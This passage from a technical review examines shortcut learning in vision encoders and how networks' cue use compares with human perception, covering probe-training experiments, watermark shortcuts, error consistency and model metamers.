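| 1.00 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 | 83.7 |

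As $p$ rose from 0.10 to 1, conflict accuracy fell from 56.9% to 11.4% and texture choice rose from 4.9% to 85.5%. Matched accuracy rose to 100%, so a user who tested only on data like the training data would have judged the probe with the lowest conflict accuracy to be the best.

Most of the drop in conflict accuracy came after $p = 0.75$, with a fall of 12 points up to that level and another 33.5 between there and $p = 1$. At $p = 0.75$, a probe that follows texture alone is wrong on a quarter of its training images, so training favours using the object too. At $p = 1$, texture alone is enough to classify every training image correctly. The last row also shows that the probe had learned to recognise objects less well, rather than merely to favour texture when both cues were present. With the texture removed, it recognised only 35.6% of the objects, about 30 points fewer than a probe trained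 with an uninformative texture.

The encoders can't have caused these changes, because their weights were the same in every row and only the pairing of textures and labels in the probe's training data differed. A second probe on the same frozen features, trained on images in which the cue does not predict the label, therefore separates the encoder's effect from that of the probe's training data. The row with $p = 0.10$ is this control. Its probes were wrong on 43.1% of the conflict images. If those errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the probes would have chosen the texture's class on 4.8% of the images, and they chose it on 4.9%. On average, then, the features did not bias the probes toward texture when texture did not predict the label. If these probes had still chosen the texture's class often, the encoder would have been the more likely cause.

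A version with handwritten digits adds a second control and uses ten sets of features, including two from untrained networks. At $p = 1$ the average conflict accuracy was 0.5%, so no set can have exceeded 5%, and even the probes on untrained networks followed the texture. The encoders did differ in how easily a probe could read the digits' shapes, and this largely predicted their conflict accuracy when texture was uninformative.

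The pattern also held for fainter and stronger overlays, although fainter ones had less effect. At $p = 1$, conflict accuracy was 28.2% with the faintest overlay and 7.8% with the strongest. Weak probes do not explain the pattern, because two probes on the same vision transformer both reached about 89% in the matched test. Under conflict, the one trained at $p = 0.50$ scored 72.5%, and the one trained on degraded images with $p = 1$ scored 3.7%. Degrading the training images therefore does not prevent the shortcut if the texture still identifies the label.

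The averages are weak evidence about self-supervised learning in particular. One of the seven sets of CIFAR-10 features was raw pixels, and only DINOv2 came from an encoder trained without labels or captions. The textures were also artificial. But the argument about the probe holds however the encoder was trained, and it applies to hospitals as well as textures. If most of the tumour slides in a probe's training set come from one hospital, the probe's mistakes reveal little about the encoder until someone balances the hospitals and retrains the probe.

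An encoder that passes an audit can still fail it after careless fine-tuning. Park and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch at $p = 0.10$, then continued training them at $p = 1$. Conflict accuracy fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one pass through the new data, and to zero after 48 passes. A large pretrained encoder might take longer to degrade, but these results are a good reason to repeat the conflict test after any fine-tuning.

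### A watermark for cardboard boxes

ImageNet contains a natural example in its "carton" class. Many of the class's training images have Chinese writing across the middle, apparently the names of box manufacturers or their contacts, but none of its validation images do. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) created ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The table shows how accuracy changed over all 1,000 classes and for cartons alone. CLIP needs no classifier because it can compare an image with the class names.

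| Network | Classifier | All classes (points) | Cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | Trained with the network | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | Linear probe | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | Trained with the network | −6.7 | +26 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | Linear probe | −16.0 | +22 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | Fine-tuned | −4.6 | +24 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | None | −4.5 | +12 |

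The rise in carton accuracy is the better sign of a shortcut, because a watermark that only obscured the image would lower carton accuracy too. Every network showed the rise, but it was measured on only 50 images. Each image therefore counts for 2 percentage points, and the test can't distinguish the three ViT-B/16 networks.

Overall accuracy falls both because the model classifies some images as cartons and because writing covers the object in others, making them harder to recognize. For MoCo v3 with a ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 2.9 points while accuracy fell by 20.7 points, so the second effect was probably much larger. Testing marks of the same size in a different style would help separate the two effects.

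The table also doesn't show that MoCo v3's own training created the shortcut. The probe learned from labelled ImageNet photographs in which the watermark predicts cartons, which is equivalent to a high $p$ in the texture experiments. CLIP is different because nobody trained a classifier for it on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with watermarks in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images used to train some versions of CLIP, which could explain why these versions associate the two. The CLIP model in the table was trained on another collection, so the source of its association is less certain.

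Changing only the classifier can remove much of the problem. The researchers put four classification layers on the features of the fine-tuned MAE. One was trained on ordinary images and the others on images with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds, and a further layer set the weight given to each. The rise for cartons shrank from 24 points to 6, and the fall over all classes from 4.6 to 2.5. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that watermarks also affect many other ImageNet classes, and that leaving out the most watermark-sensitive features before fine-tuning reduces reliance on watermarks with little loss of accuracy.

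Li and colleagues found that a repair for one cue can increase reliance on another. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, training the last layer on altered textures raised the carton effect from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images. Better evidence comes from their artificial dataset of cars, in which both the background and a second object usually matched the type of car. A method that used background labels reduced the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss with an unusual second object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. After fixing a probe, an auditor therefore has to retest the other suspected cues.

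*SwordBench* (2026) shows how easy it is to mistake a probe's behavior for the encoder's in such tests. It lists pairs of an object and a printed word, such as a photograph with "church" written across it, that lower the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The benchmark deliberately prints each class's name on the training images to make the classifiers more sensitive to watermarks. The result therefore shows that DINOv2's features distinguish the words well enough for a probe to use them, but not that DINOv2, which never trained on captions, reads.

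### Do captions reduce the reliance?

Language-supervised encoders look worse than self-supervised ones in most of these comparisons, but the evidence is mixed on how they compare with supervised networks. CLIP lost 4.5 points of accuracy when logos appeared on trucks, while a supervised network lost 0.6. However, the carton watermark affected CLIP by 12 points and a supervised transformer of similar size by 34.

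The main evidence for captions comes from Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They gave each of five chest conditions a different symbol and printed the symbols on X-rays. In the training set, 81% of the images had the symbols for the patient's conditions, 9% had the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% had none. They trained one ResNet-50 to predict the conditions from labels. They trained another to match X-rays with the radiologists' reports, as CLIP does, and also to match two altered copies of the same X-ray. They then trained both further on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

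In the hardest test, the symbol for a condition appeared only on images of patients who did not have it. The metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a score near zero means the symbol almost always leads the network to rank the two patients in the wrong order. After the further training, the supervised network scored 0.012 and the network trained on reports scored 0.648.

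Two details weaken this apparently large advantage for reports. Before the further training, the report network scored only 0.165, compared with 0.686 on the same X-rays without symbols, so it had also learned the shortcut, though less completely than the supervised network, which scored 0.001. Most of its lead appeared after the further training, when the two networks also differed in their output layers. The supervised network kept its old layer, which had learned to rely on the symbols, while the report network received a new one trained only on clean images. A fair comparison would give both a new layer. Palepu and Beam interpret the result as faster forgetting of shortcuts, and their data are consistent with that, but the new output layer could account for much of it.

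They attribute the smaller reliance to the fact that a report contains far more detail than five yes-or-no labels, so a symbol predicts less of it. That is plausible for a symbol, but a cue that predicts the report's wording, such as a hospital with its own phrases, could be more useful to an encoder trained on reports than to a supervised one.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied another medical version of CLIP, this time with shortcuts already present in the data. They froze its ResNet-50 and trained 17 linear probes at different depths to detect a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart in two public X-ray collections. The final probes ranked patients well, but their confidence scores were a poor guide to how often they were right. Confidence curves across the layers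 suggested that different shortcuts emerge at different depths, and the researchers conclude that the model remains vulnerable to them.

This is consistent with a smaller reliance on shortcuts than in supervised networks, since a model can be better than the alternative and still be unsafe. The probes were also trained on the collections that contain the shortcuts, so part of the problem may again lie in the probes. Probing by layer is a useful addition to an audit because, if a cue becomes influential only in the last few layers, a user can try building the classifier on an earlier one.

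## How people weight visual cues and how self-supervised networks compare

An audit can show that a network uses a cue, but not whether it relies on the cue too much. To judge that, researchers often compare the network with human vision. People also combine several cues to judge what they see, and psychologists can measure how much each cue contributes.

### Measuring a cue weight

Suppose a person looks at a raised ridge while holding it between finger and thumb. The equipment makes the ridge look 58 mm tall and feel 52 mm tall, a conflict small enough to go unnoticed. The person then compares it with ridges that look and feel the same height, until one of them seems just as tall. If that ridge measures 56.8 mm, the weight of vision is

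$$w_V = \frac{56.8 - 52}{58 - 52} = 0.8.$$

A *cue weight* is how much a judgement shifts when one cue changes and the others stay the same. Here, a 1 mm change in the visible height would shift the judgement by 0.8 mm.

The best weights depend on how precise each cue is. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the errors a person makes with cue $i$ alone, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the most precise combined estimate uses the weights

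$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ mm for vision and 2 mm for touch, the reliabilities $1/\sigma^2$ are 1 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm, so it is slightly more precise than vision alone.

People come close to this rule. In one such experiment, four people judged the height of ridges while the experimenters added different amounts of noise to the visible surface. By touch, they could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height. By sight, the figure was 4% without noise and 20% with the most noise. The rule predicts that the weight given to vision falls from about 0.82 to 0.15 over this range, and the measured weights were similar. The noise level changed randomly between trials, so people must have adjusted their weights during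 the one second they had with each ridge.

### Why shape bias is a different quantity

People had a shape bias of 95.9% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22.1% for a supervised ResNet-50. Shape bias is the share of choices that matched an image's shape rather than its texture, so these figures are not cue weights, which measure how far a judgement moves when a cue changes.

Suppose an observer gives shape a weight of 0.6 and texture 0.4, finds both equally clear, and names whichever category has more support. Shape then leads by 0.2 on every image, and the shape bias is 100%. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the comparison lowers the shape bias to 98%, and a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers it to 66%. The same weights can therefore produce very different scores, depending on how noisy the decisions are.

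The size of the conflict also affects how people combine cues. In the ridge experiment, the two heights never differed by more than 11%, and people averaged them. People can't average categories such as cat and elephant, and when cues disagree this strongly, an observer may ignore one of them altogether.

A shape-bias score also doesn't account for how clearly the observer can perceive each cue. Hermann and colleagues found that people could seldom name the texture in the conflict images, and someone who can hardly identify the texture should follow the shape even without a general preference for shapes. In the supervised ResNet-50 they tested, texture was easier to decode than shape. People and networks might therefore both be following the clearer cue, and differ mainly in which cue is clearer to them. This is only a possibility, because the decoding scores are a rough stand-in for $\sigma$.

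An auditor could run a closer equivalent of the ridge experiment on a frozen encoder. This would involve rendering tilted surfaces whose outline and texture both indicate the angle of tilt, and training a probe to estimate the angle from images in which the two agree. Testing the probe with each cue alone gives the two values of $\sigma$ and hence the predicted weights. Testing it on images in which the cues differ by a few degrees gives the actual weights. Blurring the texture should lower its weight. The auditor should not retrain the probe for each level of blur, because retraining would let it learn new weights, whereas people adjusted theirs from one trial to the next.

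Some shortcut experiments come close to this design, such as those that varied how often a texture matched the label. But they changed how well a cue predicted the answer during *training*, whereas the ridge experiment changed how clear the cue was at the moment of judgement. A network could handle one kind of unreliability well and the other badly. For example, it might learn that texture is usually a good guide but still fail to discount it in a blurred photograph.

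### Equal accuracy on a pretext task

People can attempt many pretext tasks themselves. Doersch and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that people do about as well as their patch-position network, which was right 38.4% of the time on 256 pairs of patches from each of 500 photographs, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They give no score for people and do not say how many took part or how long they could look. The remark suggests that the task is hard, but it is too informal to support a detailed comparison.

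Even identical scores would be little evidence that a person and the network use the same cues. If each were right on 38.4% of the pairs, and their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 15% of the pairs and both wrong on about 38%, so their results would match on 53%. With the same scores, their results could also match on every pair, or they could have no correct pairs in common. A person might recognise an ear and a paw and work out how they fit together, while the network might succeed on other pairs by using dark corners or colour fringes.

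People did worse than the network at detecting cropped photographs in Van Hoorick and Vondrick's test. Part of the network's accuracy came from fine lens defects, so its higher score does not mean that it understood the photographs better.

Similarly, a person and a network that judge playback direction equally well could easily be using different information. In the tests reported in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, people did worst on clips with repetitive motion, as one would expect if they judged by the events shown. The network that Wei and colleagues trained relied partly on a faint flicker in black borders, which few people would notice.

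Comparing the cues that people and networks use requires testing both on the same edited clips or photographs. If blanking the borders lowers the network's accuracy but leaves people's unchanged, only the network used the borders. An edit that affects both equally is weaker evidence of a shared cue, because it may have removed more than one cue.

### Contrastive encoders and people

Object recognition allows a more thorough comparison because laboratories have recorded people's answers for thousands of individual images. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) compared people with 24 supervised networks and eight contrastive ones. The contrastive networks were three sizes of SimCLR, two versions of MoCo, PIRL, InfoMin and InsDis. Each contrastive encoder had a linear classifier trained on labelled ImageNet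 photographs.

Most of the contrastive encoders had a strong texture bias, like the supervised networks. The three SimCLR encoders followed texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of the decisions that matched either cue, a shape bias of about 39% to 42%. This was similar to the 39% shape bias of Inception-V3, a supervised network, and far below the human score.

Twelve other tests used distorted photographs. Most contrastive encoders performed about as poorly on them as supervised networks. SimCLR did much better on images with added noise, low contrast, or only fine detail left, although it had not trained on those distortions.

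Networks and people also made different kinds of mistakes. As noise increased, people spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while networks increasingly gave the same answer for every image. This answer was "knife" for the supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for the three contrastive encoders examined. An observer that discounts unreliable evidence should have no reason to favor clocks when an image is mostly noise. These networks seem to have treated the noise as evidence for a category, although the way the researchers combined 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories may have contributed.

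*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SimCLR's advantage on distorted images came from its contrastive task or its image augmentations. Supervised networks trained with the same augmentations handled the distortions just as well, so the contrastive task itself had brought the encoder no closer to human robustness. This agrees with the earlier finding that augmentation affects shape bias more than the training objective does.

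The 2021 comparison covered 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, and included 85,120 answers from 90 people. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Training on more images had the largest effect. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images had a higher average accuracy than people, as did a supervised network that also learned from 300 million images with machine-made labels, but no model matched the human shape bias.

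A high shape bias did not make a network human-like in other ways. The study included five networks with adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The stronger this training was, the more the network followed shape on conflict images. But it also became more sensitive to ordinary distortions, and turning the images by 90 degrees halved or nearly halved accuracy.

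All eight self-supervised models in these two studies were contrastive and used the ResNet-50 architecture. The results therefore provide little evidence about masked models such as MAE, or about DINOv2, which did much better than supervised networks on the visual anagrams.

### Do they fail on the same images?

Accuracy alone can't show whether two observers find the same images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with *error consistency*, which is agreement on which images are right and wrong beyond what the two accuracies imply. They define it as

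$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected share, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would produce:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Suppose a person is right on 80% of the images, a network is right on 90%, and they agree on 80%. The expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so

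$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.23.$$

When two observers agree on 80% of images, most of that agreement follows from both usually being right. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images. The measure ignores *which* wrong answer each observer gives, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

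The researchers tested people and supervised networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images. One of the networks, CORnet-S, has recurrent connections and was then the leading model of the primate visual system on the Brain-Score benchmark.

| Pair of observers | Average $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
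| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The errors of different supervised networks overlapped far more than those of different people, but the networks' errors hardly overlapped with people's. Geirhos and colleagues then found that the errors of contrastive encoders overlapped with those of supervised networks as much as errors did within each group of networks.

This similarity between contrastive and supervised networks may come partly from their classifiers, which all learned from labelled ImageNet photographs and may have picked up the same shortcuts. Comparing the encoders through nearest neighbours would show more clearly whether the encoders themselves are similar.

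Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks fail in similar ways because they train on similar data and find the same shortcuts. If so, the data should matter more than the architecture. They report that two networks with the same architecture, trained on very different datasets, agreed much less than two networks with different architectures trained on the same dataset. A ResNet-50 also agreed more with a flexible vision transformer than with a network restricted to tiny areas of the image, which cannot use all the same shortcuts. These results support the explanation but don't identify which shortcuts the networks share.

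### How much can a consistency score show?

Error consistency depends on accuracy more than its formula suggests. Two observers with accuracies of 80% and 90% can agree on at most 90% of the images, so their $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.16/0.26, or about 0.62. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that many comparisons between people and models involve much larger differences in accuracy, and so could never have produced a high score.

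The limit is especially severe for cue-conflict images, where a network that follows texture is usually wrong if the shape counts as the correct answer. If a person is right on 80% of the images and a network on 15%, $\kappa$ is at most about 0.08, even if the person is also right on every image the network gets right. The values near 0.07 in the table may therefore be close to the highest those networks could have achieved, in which case they are mostly another measure of the networks' texture bias. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%, which would allow a $\kappa$ of up to 0.56.

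In the 2021 comparison, more accurate models also made more human-like errors on five of the 17 image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. People were more accurate than the models on these five sets, so a model that improves comes closer to human accuracy, which raises its highest possible $\kappa$. This alone may explain some of the increase in human-like errors. On the other 12 sets, where the models were more accurate than people, greater accuracy did not bring more human-like errors.

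Klein and colleagues also explain $\kappa$ in terms of copying. If one observer copies a share $p_{\text{copy}}$ of the other's results, right or wrong, and is otherwise independent, then $\kappa$ equals $p_{\text{copy}}$ when both have the same accuracy. The score of 0.331 for two people is what we would expect if one person copied about a third of the other's successes and failures.

When the accuracies differ, the share of copied results that corresponds to a given $\kappa$ depends on who copies from whom. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 90%, a $\kappa$ of 0.23 corresponds to the network copying 19% of the person's results, or to the person copying 33% of the network's. If people are right on exactly half the images, $\kappa$ equals the share a network copies from them, whatever the network's own accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using images hard enough that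 people get only half of them right when comparing several networks with people. As a more general target, they suggest an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

The scores are also noisy. In simulations with a true $\kappa$ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 images. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, it would be about 0.3 with the 160 silhouettes and 0.13 with 1,000 images. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer. Small samples also tend to give $\kappa$ values that are too low when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

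They then recalculated the 2021 comparison with confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the recorded answers. The gap between people and networks remained. The ranking of the networks was less certain, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The resampled rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original (Kendall's $\tau$), so roughly 94% of the pairs of models kept their order. The broad ranking is therefore fairly stable, but a small lead over the next model means little. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, a CLIP model came first and any of the top ten could have been second.

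Error consistency can show that two observers work differently, but not that they use the same cue. For example, two networks might both fail on dark photographs, one because it can't detect the outline and the other because it can't detect the colour. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### Images that only the network recognises

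Measuring error consistency requires images on which people and networks make mistakes. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked instead for differences between images that a network ignores (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, 2023). In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an image that produces almost the same activity in a network as a given photograph.

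To make one, the researchers chose a layer of the network and recorded its activity $f(x)$ for a photograph $x$. They started from random noise and changed its pixels step by step to reduce the distance

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert,$$

where $x'$ is the changing image. The network's weights stayed fixed. Once the activity matches at one layer, it also matches at every later layer, so the network gives both images the same class. Everything that still differs between the two images is something the network has discarded by that layer.

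People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which resembled the photographs. Recognition got worse with each later stage and was close to guessing for the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with ten supervised vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Feather and colleagues report the same problem in networks trained without labels, so human labels are not its cause.

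Changes to training and architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised natural photographs much better than any model's metamers. Other networks also had trouble recognising one network's metamers, and their accuracy predicted people's accuracy well. Each model therefore seems to be insensitive to some image differences that affect both people and other models.

This result probably differs from the finding of shared errors among networks because the two tests use different images. Photographs and edited photographs resemble the training data, for which networks may all find the same solutions. Metamers start from noise and can end up very different from any photograph, and training did little to determine how a network should respond to such images.

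Metamers are useful in an audit because nobody has to suspect a particular cue beforehand. If a photograph of a truck and its metamer share only a logo, the logo is a candidate shortcut. But most late-stage metamers are too hard to interpret in this way. An unrecognisable metamer also does not prove that a network uses a shortcut on real photographs, because the network might respond to the truck's shape in photographs and respond in the same way to certain noise patterns that no camera would record.

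### Gloss, where an unsupervised network was closer to people

Judging whether a surface is glossy is difficult because its highlights depend on its shape and lighting as well as its material. People make systematic mistakes, such as seeing the same material as more or less glossy when its surface is bumpier or the lighting is different. *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) tested whether a network that learned from images alone would make the same mistakes.

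They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces that were either glossy or matte, with varying colour, depth of relief and lighting. Ten copies of an unsupervised network, a PixelVAE, learned to compress each image into ten numbers and to predict its pixels one after another. Like the other encoders, the PixelVAE is self-supervised because its targets come from the images, but its training doesn't involve matching views or hiding patches. Ten copies of a supervised ResNet, which also had a layer of ten numbers, learned to label the images as glossy or matte.

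The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's ten numbers to separate glossy from matte images. Accuracy was 99.3% for the unsupervised networks and 99.4% for the supervised ones. They used an image's distance from the classifier's decision boundary as the measure of gloss.

The unsupervised and supervised networks differed, however, in how well they predicted people's judgments of gloss. Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces, which ranged from almost matte to almost mirror-like, on a scale from 1 to 6. The unsupervised networks accounted for 84% of the variation in these ratings on average, and the supervised networks for 40%. According to Storrs and colleagues, the unsupervised networks also predicted the ratings better than the surfaces' true reflectance did, and predicted illusions of gloss in individual images.

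The supervised and unsupervised networks were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how well they matched human judgements of gloss, probably because of what else they had learned. The supervised networks mostly separated glossy from matte surfaces and kept less information about lighting and relief. The unsupervised networks had to account for everything that changed the pixels and separated the causes imperfectly, so lighting and shape could still affect their gloss estimates, as they do in people.

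The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the supervised networks, which learned a yes-or-no distinction from surfaces at only two levels of gloss, while people rated many intermediate levels. A supervised network trained on continuous values might have matched the ratings better. The training images also came from a small artificial world with six lighting environments and contained no logos, backgrounds or lens defects that could have served as shortcuts.

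Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, collected gloss ratings for thousands of rendered objects. People agreed with each other, but their ratings departed systematically from the true reflectance. Very small networks could be trained to reproduce these ratings, whereas estimating the true reflectance required deep ones. Human-like mistakes about gloss therefore don't require unsupervised learning. People may judge gloss by a fairly simple rule that usually works, much like a shortcut.

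### What makes a comparison fair

In the 2021 comparison, 90 people viewed images in a dark room. Each image appeared on a calibrated screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The short exposure limits how much the brain can reprocess an image, which makes human vision more comparable to a network that passes information forward only once. People might do better with more time, so a claim that a model beats people on these images applies only to brief viewing.

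People and networks also had different answer options. A person who sees only a vague animal can guess among the few animal categories on the screen, while a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes may spread its probability across dozens of breeds.

Some cues may have been too small for people to see. Each image was 224 pixels wide and covered three degrees of the visual field, so one pixel covered about 0.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). That is near the limit of normal sharp vision, and people see fine colour detail less well than fine differences in brightness. A colour fringe one pixel wide would therefore be practically invisible. If people ignore such a fringe in an experiment, they may be unable to see it rather than giving it a low weight. Enlarging the image would distinguish between these explanations.

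The choice of test images can bias a comparison between people and networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues gradually cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. Between the last recognisable version and the first unrecognisable one, human accuracy fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the computer models' accuracy fell by only 14. The pattern reversed when a network's own recognition determined where the cropping stopped, with the network showing a fairly large drop and people a small one. The original result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that people depend on precise arrangements of features and machines do not. Both seem most sensitive at the point where their own recognition begins to fail.

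The shape-texture images involve a similar choice, since the researchers selected the source pictures by whether networks, not people, could recognise them. This may be one reason people found the textures so hard to name.

Visual experience is harder to equalise. People spend years looking at moving scenes with two eyes, while most of the networks in these comparisons learned from still photographs from the web. Geirhos and colleagues mention one attempt to narrow this difference, in which Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained a self-supervised network on video data from infants. The network categorised objects well on some small datasets, so such experience can teach a network useful features, but again we can't tell from accuracy whether the network and a child use the same cues.

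The large effect of dataset size in the 2021 comparison supports the same conclusion. If a network's errors become more human-like when it is trained on more images, a difference between a person and an ImageNet network may reflect what each has been exposed to rather than how each learns. Testing the effect of the learning method requires a supervised and a self-supervised network trained on the same images, ideally with the same alterations, as in the SimCLR comparison.

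### Should networks weight cues as people do?

Under the reliability rule, the weight an observer should give a cue depends on how precisely that observer can measure it, so the best weights for a network may differ from a person's. A network that measures texture more precisely than a person does has good reason to give it more weight, provided that texture remains a good guide to the answer. The rule assumes that cues are right on average and differ only in their random error. A logo that used to appear with trucks and now appears on buses breaks this assumption, because it is easy to read precisely but points to the wrong answer.

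Whether a network should weight visual cues as people do depends on its purpose. An encoder for a search engine should probably group photographs in ways that people find sensible, and a model of gloss perception should reproduce human mistakes. A robot estimating how slippery a floor is needs the true properties of the surface, so copying human errors about gloss would make its estimates worse. For satellite photographs or tissue slides, ordinary human vision is a poor guide to which details matter.

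Human judgment can still help an auditor decide which cues to test. If a network's accuracy depends on something that people can't see or would consider irrelevant, such as flicker in a black border or the make of a camera, the auditor has good reason to test whether that cue will remain reliable in the later task. It is less safe to assume that a cue is reliable because people can use it too. Chest X-rays carry writing that people can read, and a radiologist who knew which hospital used which label could exploit it just as a network does.
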